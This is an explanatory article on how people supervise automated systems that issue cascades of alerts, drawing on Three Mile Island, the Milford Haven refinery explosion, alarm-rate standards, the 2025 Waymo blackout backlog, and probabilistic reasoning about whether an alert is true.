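# Human oversight of automated systems that issue cascades of interacting alerts

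## What an alert cascade is and what it asks of a supervisor

Power plants, aircraft, hospital wards and spacecraft rely on automated systems that alert a supervisor when something may be wrong. The supervisor is whoever watches the system and can intervene. When one part of a complex system fails, the failure tends to affect other parts, and the supervisor gets many signals at once. Some come from the original fault and some from its consequences. Others are wrong, and occasionally two signals call for opposite actions. Researchers have studied how people cope with this since at least the 1970s, and people who oversee AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions in software) now face a similar problem.

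A standard example is the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where one of two reactors partly melted on March 28, 1979. At 4:00:36 a.m., the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators began to stop. The steam generators carry heat away from the reactor, so the water around the reactor core heated up and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, and eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the reactor shut down automatically. Up to this point the plant had responded as designed. About five seconds later, the pressure had dropped far enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open.

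From then on, the reactor was losing cooling water. The operators took a light on their panel to mean that the valve had closed. But the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island later found that the light showed only that the control system had sent the valve a signal to close.

More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages of the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones or pick out the ones that mattered. Craig Faust, one of the two operators in the room when the first alarm sounded, later recalled wanting to throw the alarm panel away because it gave him no useful information.

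Two minutes in, emergency pumps started automatically and began pushing about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor system. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the system's pressure. They had been trained to fear a completely full system, in which pressure is hard to control, so they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute.

The *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, explains why the staff trusted the pressurizer level so much. The vessel around the core was always full in normal operation, so it had no gauge to show whether water covered the core, and the staff assumed that a high level in the pressurizer meant that it did. Within about six minutes of the first pump stopping, this assumption was badly wrong. Water in the reactor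 was boiling, and the steam was pushing liquid up into the pressurizer, so the level there rose while the core was running dry.

The operators wrongly concluded that the valve was shut and the system had too much water. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. The President's Commission judged that if the operators had left the emergency pumps running at full flow, the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open.

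The operators had evidence against their view. The pipe leading away from the relief valve was hot, and one emergency procedure treated a temperature of 200°F there as a sign of an open valve. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, remembered readings of about 230°F, and the highest recorded temperature was 285°F. But one of the valves had been leaking slightly, so the pipe usually ran hot, and Zewe also expected it to hold some heat from when the relief valve had opened as it should. The operators could therefore reasonably explain each reading without changing their view of the plant.

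### Alerts, cascades and floods

An alert is a signal from an automated system that something may need a person's attention. Many industries use the term "alarm", often with a stricter meaning. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that an alarm should direct the operator towards a condition that needs timely assessment or action, and that every alarm should have a defined response. Many alarms in use do not meet these requirements.

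Alerts can fail in two ways. A false alert reports a condition that is absent, as when shower steam sets off a smoke detector. A nuisance alert is correct but calls for no action, as when an operator stops a pump and an alarm reports that it has stopped. The two need different remedies, since a better sensor reduces false alerts but not nuisance alerts. The hot pipe at Three Mile Island had much the same effect as a nuisance alert repeated for weeks, because its temperature really was high but didn't matter until the morning of the accident.

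The relief-valve light fits neither definition, because it wasn't an alert. It falsely reassured the operators, who had no particular reason to question it. Any account of alerts has to cover this case, because a supervisor also draws conclusions from indicators that show no problem.

An alert cascade is a sequence of alerts linked by a shared cause or by one fault triggering the next. An alert flood occurs when alerts arrive too fast for one person to assess each one. The process industries, such as oil refining and chemicals, commonly set the threshold at ten alerts in ten minutes. The rate at Three Mile Island was many times higher, but it may not have been extreme. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* (Stanton et al.) cites a 1992 estimate that a major incident in a nuclear power station may produce between 50 and 300 alarms a minute. Even at 50 a minute, the operator gets a new alarm every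 1.2 seconds and barely has time to read it.

People often use "flood" and "cascade" interchangeably, but either can occur without the other. Stanton et al. note that an avalanche of alarms can follow a change in a plant's operating mode, even when nothing is broken. A cascade can also involve only a few alerts. When an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 in 1970, the engineer watching the alarms on the ground remembered five or six lights. That was few enough for anyone to read, but it was hard to understand how they were connected. Cutting the number of alerts helps with a flood, but it may do very little for a supervisor who can't tell how six alerts are related.

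### How alerts interact

In a cascade, the meaning of one alert depends on the others. A supervisor therefore cannot just work through them one by one as quickly as possible, as they could if the alerts were independent. This dependence takes at least four forms.

Many alerts can share a cause. Lightning struck Apollo 12 shortly after its launch in 1969. The NASA history *First Phase of Lunar Exploration Completed* records that the commander, Pete Conrad, heard the master alarm and found the warning panel "a sight to behold". A crew that treated every light on such a panel as a separate failure would search for many causes instead of one.

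One fault can also trigger the next. On Apollo 13, an exploding oxygen tank knocked out electrical power, which raised a low-voltage alarm, as Jerry Woodfill, the engineer at the console, explains in Sky at Night Magazine's *NASA's Jerry Woodfill recalls the events of Apollo 13*. The alarm correctly indicated an electrical problem, but the original fault was in the oxygen tank.

One alert can hide another by taking its place. The President's Commission found that the printer logging alarms at Three Mile Island fell far behind events, so new alarms had to wait behind old ones to be printed, and that it jammed at one point, losing part of the record. One problem can also displace another in a person's attention. Eight minutes into the accident, the crew discovered that two valves on the emergency water lines to the steam generators were closed, and Faust opened them. The fault was real and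 the crew fixed it correctly. The closed valves had no significant effect on the outcome, but they occupied the crew's attention while the relief valve went on leaking.

Finally, two signals can require opposite actions. In the same control room, the high pressurizer level was a reason to add less water, while the falling pressure was a reason to add more. George Kunder, a technical superintendent who arrived about 45 minutes into the accident, had always seen the two move together and had never seen the level so high while the pressure was low. A supervisor can't resolve a conflict like this by responding to each signal separately, however carefully. The supervisor has to decide which one to believe, or find an explanation under which both are true. Here, a leak at the top of the pressurizer explained both, but the operators had ruled it out because of the light.

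### Why alerts compete when the supervisor is busiest

Unlike a technician repairing a radio on a workbench, the supervisor of a running plant has to diagnose a fault while the plant keeps changing, and somebody has to keep the plant safe in the meantime. David Woods, a researcher at Ohio State University who studied this kind of work in cockpits, operating theatres and control rooms, treated alarm systems from the mid-1990s as tools for directing attention. On that view, an alarm is useful if it moves the person's attention to a better place than where it was, given everything else going on, and even an accurate alarm can do harm by interrupting.

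Woods and Patterson (2000), in *How Unexpected Events Produce An Escalation Of Cognitive And Coordinative Demands*, explain why the interruptions come at the worst time. A fault sends disturbances through the system along its physical and functional connections, and each disturbance changes the data and may raise further alarms. As the disturbances spread, the supervisor has more to monitor, more possible explanations to weigh, and more people to inform and consult, and has to revise plans that made sense a few minutes earlier. These demands rise together because the same fault drives them. If the supervisor also has to silence alarms or find the right screen, that work adds to the load.

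Three Mile Island followed this course closely. Within the first 40 minutes, Edward Frederick, the other operator, also took a phone call about more than six feet of water in the reactor building's basement, checked the figure on the computer, and recommended that the crew turn off the pumps that were moving the water elsewhere. By six o'clock managers were holding a conference call. One participant, from the company that had supplied the reactor, remembered asking whether anyone had shut the backup valve that could stop the leak. The crew closed it at 6:22. It is unclear whether his question prompted them to. Frederick testified once that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested it, and another time that the operators closed the valve because they could think of nothing else to try. If either suggestion did prompt the closure, it came from someone who had not spent the previous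 two hours dealing with the alarms.

Woods and Patterson concluded that automation should not be judged by the work it saves on average, though designers often justify it that way. If 100 alarms sound in a control room within ten minutes and none sound for the rest of the day, the 24-hour average is about four alarms an hour, which makes the room look quiet. The psychologist Earl Wiener used the term "clumsy automation" for systems that help in slack periods and add work in busy ones.

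Woods and Patterson base their case on observations of real and simulated incidents in several fields, and they don't measure how steeply the demands rise or at what point people fail. They also describe past remedies that failed. In the early 1980s the nuclear industry tried to automate fault diagnosis, but they say the resulting systems made the data overload worse, and the industry gave up the attempt. Later, developers built AI diagnostic programs that explained their reasoning. The explanation came all at once, after the program had reached its answer, when the person was already busy with the next development and had to stop and fit the explanation to everything else on the displays. Many people ignored the programs. These programs were far weaker than current AI models, but much of the complaint was about timing and extra work, which more accurate explanations don't fix by themselves.

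### The supervisor's tasks

Stanton (1994) cites a 1983 review by William Rouse that sorted fault handling into three categories, which were recognition and classification, planning, and evaluation and monitoring. Someone facing a cascade may find a finer division useful, with five tasks in roughly the order they come up.

1. Notice the alert. At Three Mile Island some of the key indicators were on the back of the control panel.
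2. Confirm it, which means checking it against other evidence before acting. Woodfill told Sky at Night Magazine that when the Apollo 13 alarms came on, he first feared that his own system had caused the problem. The check matters just as much for a reassuring signal, such as a light that seems to show a closed valve.
3. Find the cause, or at least enough of it to choose what to do.
4. Follow a procedure. The plant's procedure for a stuck relief valve failed to state that the reactor would go on losing coolant until someone closed the backup valve. After the accident the industry wrote symptom-based procedures, which a crew can follow before it knows the cause.
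5. Decide whether to continue or stop. Stopping may not end the danger: the reactor shut down within seconds, and the leftover heat in its fuel was still enough to wreck it.

Supervisors do not always carry out these tasks in order. Woods and Patterson describe a space shuttle launch in which the demands also escalated but the team coped. Several minutes into the climb, a controller noticed an unexpected drop in hydraulic fluid. The controllers immediately recognized a leak, quickly calculated that its rate was below the limit for aborting the flight, and let the shuttle go on to orbit. They worked on the diagnosis afterward, changing the order in which the crew would shut down the auxiliary power units to learn more about the leak. They could do the fifth task before the third because somebody had set the abort limit in advance. They also had an open audio channel, which let the other controllers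 overhear the news without anyone stopping to brief them.

People now do the same five tasks for AI agents. They notice when an agent asks for permission or monitoring software flags one of its actions, check the flag against what the agent did, try to work out why, apply any instructions their organization has written, and decide whether the agent may continue. Like the relief-valve light, an agent's report that it has finished a step is evidence that it issued the command, but someone still has to check the result.

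## Limiting the alerts each person must handle

A supervisor can confirm an alert, or look for its cause, only if there is time to read it. On July 24, 1994, two operators at the Texaco refinery near Milford Haven, in Wales, had almost no time to read theirs. A thunderstorm that morning had upset several units, and the staff kept one of them running, a cracking unit that turned heavy oil into lighter products. Liquid kept flowing into one of its vessels after the outlet valve had shut. When the vessel filled, the liquid escaped through the relief valves into the flare system, which burns off waste gas and could not handle so much liquid. A pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons leaked out and exploded.

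HSE investigators counted 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or 25 a minute. If the two operators had shared them evenly and done nothing else, each would have had less than five seconds per alarm. The priority labels were little help because the designers had given 87% of the system's alarms high priority.

The operators missed the simple fact that liquid was going into the vessel and none was coming out. In *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the regulator HSE blames a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open. The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island was misleading in much the same way. HSE also blames screens that gave no overview of the process, too many alarms, and attempts to keep the unit running when the staff should have shut it down.

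HSE recommended that companies limit alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor, but it did not say what that number is. It also recommended making safety-critical alarms, including those on flare systems, easy to tell from the rest, and giving operators a display of the whole process that compares inflow with outflow. It also said that a plant's ultimate safety should not depend on an operator answering an alarm.

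### How many alarms one person can handle

In 1999, the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA), whose members own and run industrial plants, proposed benchmarks for alarm rates in its Publication 191. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* gives them per ten minutes. In normal running, the goal is less than one alarm, two are manageable, and five will probably demand too much of the operator. In the first ten minutes after an upset, fewer than ten alarms are manageable, and more than 20 are hard to cope with.

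The International Society of Automation (ISA) adopted similar values in its 2009 standard, ISA-18.2: one or two alarms per ten minutes in steady running, and fewer than ten in any ten-minute period. In *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates*, Bill Hollifield, a consultant who sits on the ISA's alarm committee, converts the steady rates into about 150 alarms a day, which he calls likely to be acceptable, and about 300, which he calls the most an operator can manage. The international standard IEC 62682, first published in 2014, is based closely on ISA-18.2.

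These limits seem to rest more on surveys and working experience than on experiments. The Abnormal Situation Management (ASM) Consortium, an industry research group, studied 37 operator consoles and found an average of 2.3 alarms per ten minutes in normal operation, with a median of 1.77. An HSE study found an average of five, and at 95% of its consoles the monthly peak averaged between 31 and 50. Surveys like these show the alarm rates that control rooms tolerate, but they can't show whether operators caught the alarms that mattered.

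Hollifield offers a different kind of support by listing the work one alarm requires. The operator has to detect it, investigate, decide what to do, do it, and then watch whether it worked. If the alarm reports that a pump has stopped, the operator restarts the pump or starts the spare, and can handle several such alarms in ten minutes. A high level in a tank with three inlets and three outlets is much harder to deal with, because one or more of the six flows could be the cause. Hollifield thinks an operator might manage only a few of those alarms in an hour. A limit on the number of alarms is therefore a rough guide at best.

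The Center for Operator Performance, an Ohio-based consortium of operating companies and automation vendors, commissioned two experiments from Louisiana State University to test whether the accepted figures were correct. In one, students ran a simulated pipeline while alarms arrived at a rate of 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 every ten minutes. Their response times did not differ between the four lowest rates. At 20 alarms, they responded significantly more slowly, although the slowdown was smaller when the display grouped the alarms by priority.

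The other experiment tested refinery operators and pipeline controllers, who worked for 60 minutes at 15, 20, 25 or 30 alarms per ten minutes. They averaged 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 seconds at the highest. At 30 per ten minutes, alarms began to queue, but the operators still answered high- and medium-priority alarms about as quickly as before by spending less time on low-priority ones.

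The queue grows because alarms arrive faster than the operator can handle them. At 30 alarms per ten minutes, a new one arrives every 20 seconds. If each takes 26 seconds, the operator clears about 23 and falls about seven further behind every ten minutes. At 15 alarms per ten minutes and 19 seconds each, the same operator is busy less than half the time. The slowdown from 19 to 26 seconds contributes to the queue, because at 19 seconds per alarm the operator could have kept up with 30.

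David Strobhar and Craig Harvey describe both experiments in the Chemical Processing article and conclude that the EEMUA and ISA figures are conservative. That seems fair for the conditions they tested, but the operators had no other work to do, and a real upset also brings phone calls and repairs. Strobhar and Harvey also don't report how many people took part. The figure of 30 alarms per ten minutes is safer as a ceiling than as a target, and the rate at Milford Haven was equivalent to 250 in the same period.

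The professionals also repeated part of the students' test. At 10 alarms per 10 minutes, the two groups performed about the same, but at 20 the professionals were about twice as fast. So a manager who watches only quiet shifts would have trouble telling an expert from a beginner.

### Removing alarms one by one

The easiest remedy is to find the alarms that sound most often and fix them. Hollifield reports that 10 to 30 alarms commonly produce 60–80% of what an operator hears. In one system he describes, two alarms made up half the load, with about 48,000 instances in 30 days, or more than one a minute.

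Many of these alarms "chatter", sounding and clearing repeatedly as a reading hovers around its limit. Engineers can usually stop this with a deadband, a gap between the value that sets off the alarm and the value that clears it. For example, an alarm might sound at 100 degrees and clear only once the temperature drops below 97. A short delay before the alarm sounds has a similar effect.

After that, engineers can review every configured alarm and ask whether it calls for an action. Hollifield says that this review usually removes 50–75% of them, and that the two steps together usually bring alarm rates within the target limits. He worked for a company that sold such projects, so his figures may come from the more successful ones.

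However, reviewing alarms one at a time can do little to reduce floods. Hollifield gives the example of a week with an average of 138 alarms a day, or 0.96 per ten minutes, which meets even EEMUA's goal. That week included one flood of 118 alarms in 40 minutes and another of 134 in 30 minutes. If an operator can deal with ten alarms every ten minutes, they could not have dealt with 182 of the alarms in those two floods.

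Of the week's 966 alarms, 252 came in those 70 minutes. If engineers removed half of the others, the daily average would fall from 138 to 87, but the operator would face just as many alarms in the next flood.

This happens because the alarms in a flood are often useful on their own. When a compressor stops unexpectedly, the flow through it stops, the pressure downstream falls, and the equipment it supplies begins to go wrong too. Each of these changes may have its own alarm, which is useful when the compressor is supposed to be running. Each alarm might sound only once a month, so it never ranks near the top of a list sorted by frequency, and an engineer who reviews it on its own will rightly keep it. But 40 such alarms sound together, and engineers who review alarms one at a time never consider the 40 as a set.

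In a 2006 project, the ASM Consortium similarly found that better configuration made alarm floods significantly smaller, but still too large for a person to handle, according to Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays*. The simulated floods in a later consortium trial suggest why. They averaged 110 alarms per ten minutes, of which about 30 were distinct and the rest were repeats. Removing every repeat would still have left about 30 per ten minutes, the rate at which the professionals in the Louisiana study began to fall behind.

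### Priorities and suppression

Priorities affect which alarms an overloaded operator neglects, though they don't reduce the number of alarms. This works only if few alarms are high priority. EEMUA recommends that about 5% of alarms be high priority, 15% medium and 80% low, as *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operation's Human-Computer Interaction Technologies* (2021) notes in discussing Milford Haven. If the 275 alarms there had the same mix as the system as a whole, about 240 were high priority, compared with about 14 under EEMUA's mix. Fourteen in 11 minutes is still a lot for two people who are also running a plant, but they could have read them.

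The Louisiana experiments also support this. Grouping alarms by priority on the display helped the students more than the professionals, although 80% of the professionals preferred it. Strobhar and Harvey suggest the mix of alarms might explain the difference. The students' alarms were split evenly between three priorities, so they saw more high-priority alarms at ten alarms per ten minutes than the professionals did at 30. Sorting alarms by priority helps less when only one or two are urgent.

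Engineers set alarm priorities in advance, usually by how bad the consequences of each alarm would be on its own. In a cascade, the alarm that reveals the cause may have a low priority, so an operator who works from the top of the list may reach it last.

Suppression by plant state deals with the flood more directly, by tracking what the plant is doing and hiding the alarms that follow from it. Once a compressor has stopped, the operator sees that it has stopped and any alarms that matter while it is down, but not the alarm for low flow through it. Engineers have to work out the expected alarms for each state beforehand. They will do this for a compressor trip, but probably not for a combination of faults that nobody has imagined. Hollifield recommends the method for floods that remain after the earlier steps, but gives no measurements of how well it works.

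Suppressing alarms based on the plant's state also creates a new way to fail, because the system's information about that state may be wrong. Software that relied on a signal like the relief-valve light at Three Mile Island would hide the alarms that showed the signal was wrong. Designers can reduce the risk by using several independent measurements to determine the state and by letting operators view suppressed alarms.

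When a system can't suppress alerts automatically, operators do it by hand and have to remember which ones they switched off. The *Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Digital Control System* (2023) draws on interviews with particle accelerator operators, who said that the right settings changed with each experiment and that there was no proper record to check them against. Operators who bypassed many alarms kept personal lists. One forgot about a bypassed alarm until they noticed something irregular in the system. The guide recommends alarms that operators can customize for each set of conditions, so that they don't have to remember the settings themselves.

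### Grouping alarms by equipment

Control rooms usually show alarms in a chronological list. During an alarm flood, the list scrolls faster than anyone can read it, and important alarms move off the screen while the operator is looking elsewhere. Grouping keeps all the alarms but arranges them so that a person can take in several at once.

In *Addressing alarm flood situations in the process industries*, Laberge, Bullemer and colleagues (2014) compared a traditional alarm list with a display that showed alarms as icons along a timeline, using 24 certified operators in a simulated control room. They also taught the operators a strategy of narrowing the display to one area of equipment at a time. Operators who used the timeline with this strategy responded to more plant events and made fewer false responses than operators with the list. Since the gain came when operators combined the timeline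 with the strategy, it cannot be attributed to the display alone.

A related trial at Sasol, a South African fuel and chemicals company, shows how much depends on the strategy. The ASM Consortium recruited 45 working operators from four plants and gave each two hours of training and six simulated floods. Alarms came from six to 11 areas of the plant. The operators had to say where the problem was, which alarms were key, and what had gone wrong. The trial compared three displays: the list, a version with alarms arranged by equipment, and a timeline.

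On all three displays, operators who narrowed the view to one area, looked for a pattern there and then acknowledged the alarms together tended to score higher. This approach helped more with the timeline than with the list. Despite the training, many operators went back to their old habits and treated each display as one long list. Some believed they were doing better that way, because they were aware of fewer alarms and did not know what they were missing. The training had given them no feedback on their scores.

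Afterward, one control room tried the timeline for three months. All the operators at one console and half of those at the other chose to use it, and they asked to keep it. At the time of the trial, Laberge worked for Honeywell, which makes the control system that carries the display, so a replication by someone else would be useful. The operators' preferences are also weak evidence because some of them were so wrong about their own performance.

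Grouping suits cascades better than the other remedies, because alarms that share a cause often come from the same part of the plant. It also doesn't hide any alarms. But operators need practice to use it, and they must still do the interpretation that good suppression would have done in advance.

### Staffing for a surge

Adding people also limits each person's load. If ten people answer requests from an automated system and each request takes 30 seconds, together they can clear 20 a minute. When ten a minute arrive, they are busy half the time, so the team may look overstaffed. But if 300 more arrive at once while the normal flow continues, the team needs 30 minutes to clear the backlog.

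The team can't put all of its capacity into the backlog, because the usual ten a minute keep coming. Only the other ten a minute reduce it:

time to clear = size of surge ÷ (clearing rate − normal arrival rate) = 300 ÷ (20 − 10) = 30 minutes

If they answer in order of arrival, the last of the 300 waits 15 minutes. The same calculation for other team sizes gives these results:

| People | Cleared per minute | Time to clear the backlog | Wait for the last of the 300 |
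|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | never | 30 minutes |
| 6 | 12 | 150 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 8 | 16 | 50 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 10 | 20 | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 15 | 30 | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 20 | 40 | 10 minutes | 7.5 minutes |

Five people can handle the average load, but they never recover from the surge. With a sixth person they do recover, though it takes two and a half hours. Most of the benefit comes from having some spare capacity, which a company loses if it cuts staff to match the daily average, leaving it short in an emergency.

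The example also assumes that people work as fast under a heavy load as under a light one. The professionals in the Louisiana study took about a third longer per alarm at the highest alarm rate than at the lowest. If the ten people here slow down by the same proportion, they need 41 seconds per request and handle about 14.6 a minute. The backlog then takes about 65 minutes to clear instead of 30. This calculation still ignores the fatigue of approving requests for hours.

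If the 300 requests have nothing in common, only more people or quicker answers will help. If they share a cause, one person might be able to answer them all with a single decision, provided that the system allows it and someone notices the shared cause.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, faced a surge of this kind on December 20, 2025. A substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but in some cases a car sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed and waits for an answer.

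Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published a few days later, gives the company's first account. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in requests. The backlog delayed answers, and cars waiting for them added to the congestion. Waymo said it had introduced the checks out of caution in its early days and was now adapting them to its current scale. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) put the fleet at more than 2,500 vehicles across its cities.

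At a conference held by the California Public Utilities Commission in January, Waymo's representative declined to say how many cars had stalled, calling the information a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area at some point. They caused no notable trouble in the first hours, although some lights were dark from noon. Requests rose far above their usual level at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at 5:55.

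The vehicles made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in that period. Waymo notes that not all of these were at dark signals and that some were due to ordinary traffic. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Some later accounts reported the number of stops as a number of cars. For example, SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, almost twice as many as Waymo says were in the area.

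Waymo has not published how many requests its staff received or how long each one took, so its staffing can only be checked roughly. The company told a city hearing in March 2026 that about 70 people are on duty at any time to help its entire fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 people could handle 140 a minute. If the cars had sent a request at each of the 7,000 dark signals they crossed, the requests would have averaged about 11 a minute over the 11 hours. Even if all 7,000 had come in a single hour, the rate would have been about 117 a minute, which the staff could still have handled.

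They did not keep up, so at least one of these assumptions is wrong. Each request may have taken much longer than 30 seconds, since a jammed intersection without lights is harder to judge than an ordinary one. Many of the 70 may have been busy with other cities or other problems, or the cars may have sent several requests per signal. CBS News also reported that the cars lost contact with their base when the cellular network failed. If so, more staff would not have helped. In its filing, Waymo attributes the delays to the volume of requests and doesn't mention a lost connection.

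The effects on the city are better documented. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the fire, police and emergency departments, lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stalled car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a working fire.

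Emergency dispatchers trying to get cars moved made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. The calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. The city's agencies concede that their records can't fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the outage, and they have an interest in stricter rules. But Waymo acknowledged at the March hearing that the surge had delayed both its remote staff and its hotline.

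Most of the incident reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. This timing fits the staffing example, in which the backlog outlasts the surge, but cars returning to their depots also had to pass the dark signals.

Neither of the state's two regulators of driverless cars appears to have published a finding on what caused the backlog, but one of them, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), issued new rules in 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes standards for remote staff, reporting of immobilized vehicles, and a power to limit a company's fleet size when safety requires it. The rules also require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*. The outage did not prompt all of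 these rules, since California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* traces the duty to send cars away from emergency areas to a law passed in 2024.

Waymo told the commission in January that it had made two changes. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. This is suppression by state, as used in a refinery. The second change is an internal alert that goes off when requests about dead traffic lights suddenly increase, so that staff can act on the surge as one event. On December 20, almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of service. By March, Waymo had also introduced a triage system for operational problems and more training for hotline staff.

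The blackout marker probably addresses the cause more directly than hiring more staff would have, because one decision handles hundreds of requests. Like all suppression, it carries a risk. Waymo added the checks to keep cars from entering intersections when they shouldn't, and a car that sends fewer requests makes more of those judgments alone. Waymo has published no test of how the cars perform with the marker switched on.

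More staff would still help with surges that nobody has prepared for. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, said in the Cyprus Mail article that the government should require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. At the March hearing, Waymo would not disclose its ratio of remote staff to vehicles or say when it would increase its capacity.

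Some jams also can't be cleared one request at a time. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking one another, so staff might have had to free certain cars before others. A remote worker who answers one car's request correctly may still not know that the car in front has to move first.

On July 4, 2026, several driverless cars stalled again in San Francisco, among more than 100,000 people who had come for the fireworks. Some reportedly ran out of battery power, and tow trucks took three to four hours to remove some of them, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. The traffic lights were working that night, so a marker for blackouts would not have helped. Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state to require companies to share live data with the city and to show through testing that their cars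 can handle large public events.

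## Deciding whether an alert is true

Once a supervisor has time to read an alert, they have to decide whether to believe it. An alert about a rare danger is probably false, even when the equipment that issued it works well.

Suppose an automated system checks a pump at regular intervals, and the pump has a fault at 1% of the checks. That 1% is the base rate, meaning how often a fault is present, whether or not an alert sounds. The alert sounds at 90% of the checks when there is a fault and at 5% when there isn't. In 10,000 checks, the pump has a fault 100 times, which produces 90 true alerts. It runs normally the other 9,900 times, which produces 495 false ones. Only 90 of the 585 alerts are true, so a supervisor who hears one should put the chance of a fault at about 15%. Supervisors can easily mistake the 90% detection rate for this chance.

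### Setting the threshold

Signal detection theory, which researchers developed in the 1950s partly for work on radar, distinguishes four outcomes when a system checks for a fault. If there is a fault, an alert is a hit and silence is a miss. If there is no fault, an alert is a false alert and silence is a correct rejection.

Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) write in *Fuzzy signal detection theory* that signal detection theory is attractive mainly because it measures accuracy separately from bias. Accuracy is how well the system can tell a fault from normal running. Bias is how readily it issues an alert, which depends on the threshold an engineer has chosen, such as the vibration level that triggers it. A better sensor improves accuracy, while moving the threshold only reduces misses by adding false alerts, or the reverse.

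The table below shows the trade-off for the pump. Only the threshold changes from row to row, and the figures hold if the pump's readings follow bell curves of equal width with and without a fault.

| False alerts per 100 normal checks | Faults caught per 100 | Chance that an alert is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43 | 81% |
| 1 | 73 | 42% |
| 5 | 90 | 15% |
| 20 | 98 | 5% |

Engineers often prefer a sensitive setting because a missed fault can be disastrous and a false alert seems to take only a minute to check, though someone has to spend that minute each time. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) notes that makers of patient monitors choose sensitive settings on purpose.

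Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analyzed the alert and the person as a single system, in which software watches the process and alerts a person, who then looks more closely. The best threshold for the software alone can be a bad one for the pair. Suppose the supervisor has time to look into 600 alerts during the 10,000 checks, and recognizes every real fault they look into. At the 5% setting, they get through all 585 alerts and catch 90 faults. At the 20% setting, the software detects eight more faults but issues about 2,080 alerts. The supervisor can look into fewer than a third of them and, if they choose at random, catches about 28 faults, about 62 fewer than at the 5% setting.

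### What a second alert adds

Bayes' rule, which is used to update a probability when new evidence arrives, is easiest to apply with odds. The odds of a fault in the pump start at 1 to 99. The alert sounds 18 times as often with a fault as without one (90% ÷ 5%), so hearing it multiplies the odds by 18. They become 18 to 99, a probability of about 15%.

If a second, independent alert with the same accuracy also sounds, the odds of a fault rise by another factor of 18, to 324 to 99, which is a chance of about 77%. A third such alert would raise the chance to 98%. Independent here means that when one alert is false, the other is no more likely than usual to be false.

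Now suppose both alerts rely on the same faulty sensor. The second alert sounds whenever the first does, whether or not the pump has a fault, so it adds no information. The probability of a pump fault stays at about 15%, even after a hundred such alerts.

Many real pairs fall between these extremes. Two sensors may be separate but share a power supply or a cable, so that some of their errors coincide:

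| How often the second alert sounds when the first is false | Chance of a fault when both sound |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 77% |
| 20% | 45% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 100% (same sensor) | 15% |

Forty alerts can be overwhelming evidence or hardly any, depending on how many separate measurements produced them. A supervisor who doesn't know which alerts share a sensor can't judge the strength of the evidence by counting alerts.

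Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded a case in a San Francisco intensive care unit in which a patient's heart monitor signalled a dangerously fast rhythm. The patient was probably brushing their teeth, and the movement had disturbed six of the seven heart traces. The same disturbance appeared in the breathing signal, and the monitor's reading of 162 breaths a minute would have seemed to confirm that something was badly wrong.

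Two other instruments, a pressure line in an artery and an oxygen sensor, showed a normal pulse throughout, and either would have given a nurse independent evidence. Looking harder at the heart traces on the bedside screen would not have helped, because the screen normally showed only two of the seven traces, and the one clean trace wasn't among them.

Independent evidence is just as useful when it contradicts the alert. If the pump's first alert sounds but a second, independent alert does not, the chance of a fault falls from 15% to about 2%.

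### Compliance and reliance

In *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings*, Joachim Meyer (2001) distinguished two ways people trust an alert: compliance, which means acting when it sounds, and reliance, which means taking no precaution while it is silent.

An alert can be reliable when it is silent but unreliable when it sounds. The pump's alert is right only 15% of the time when it sounds, but when it is silent there is a fault only about once in 940 checks. The supervisor therefore has good reason to leave the pump alone during silence and to doubt each alert.

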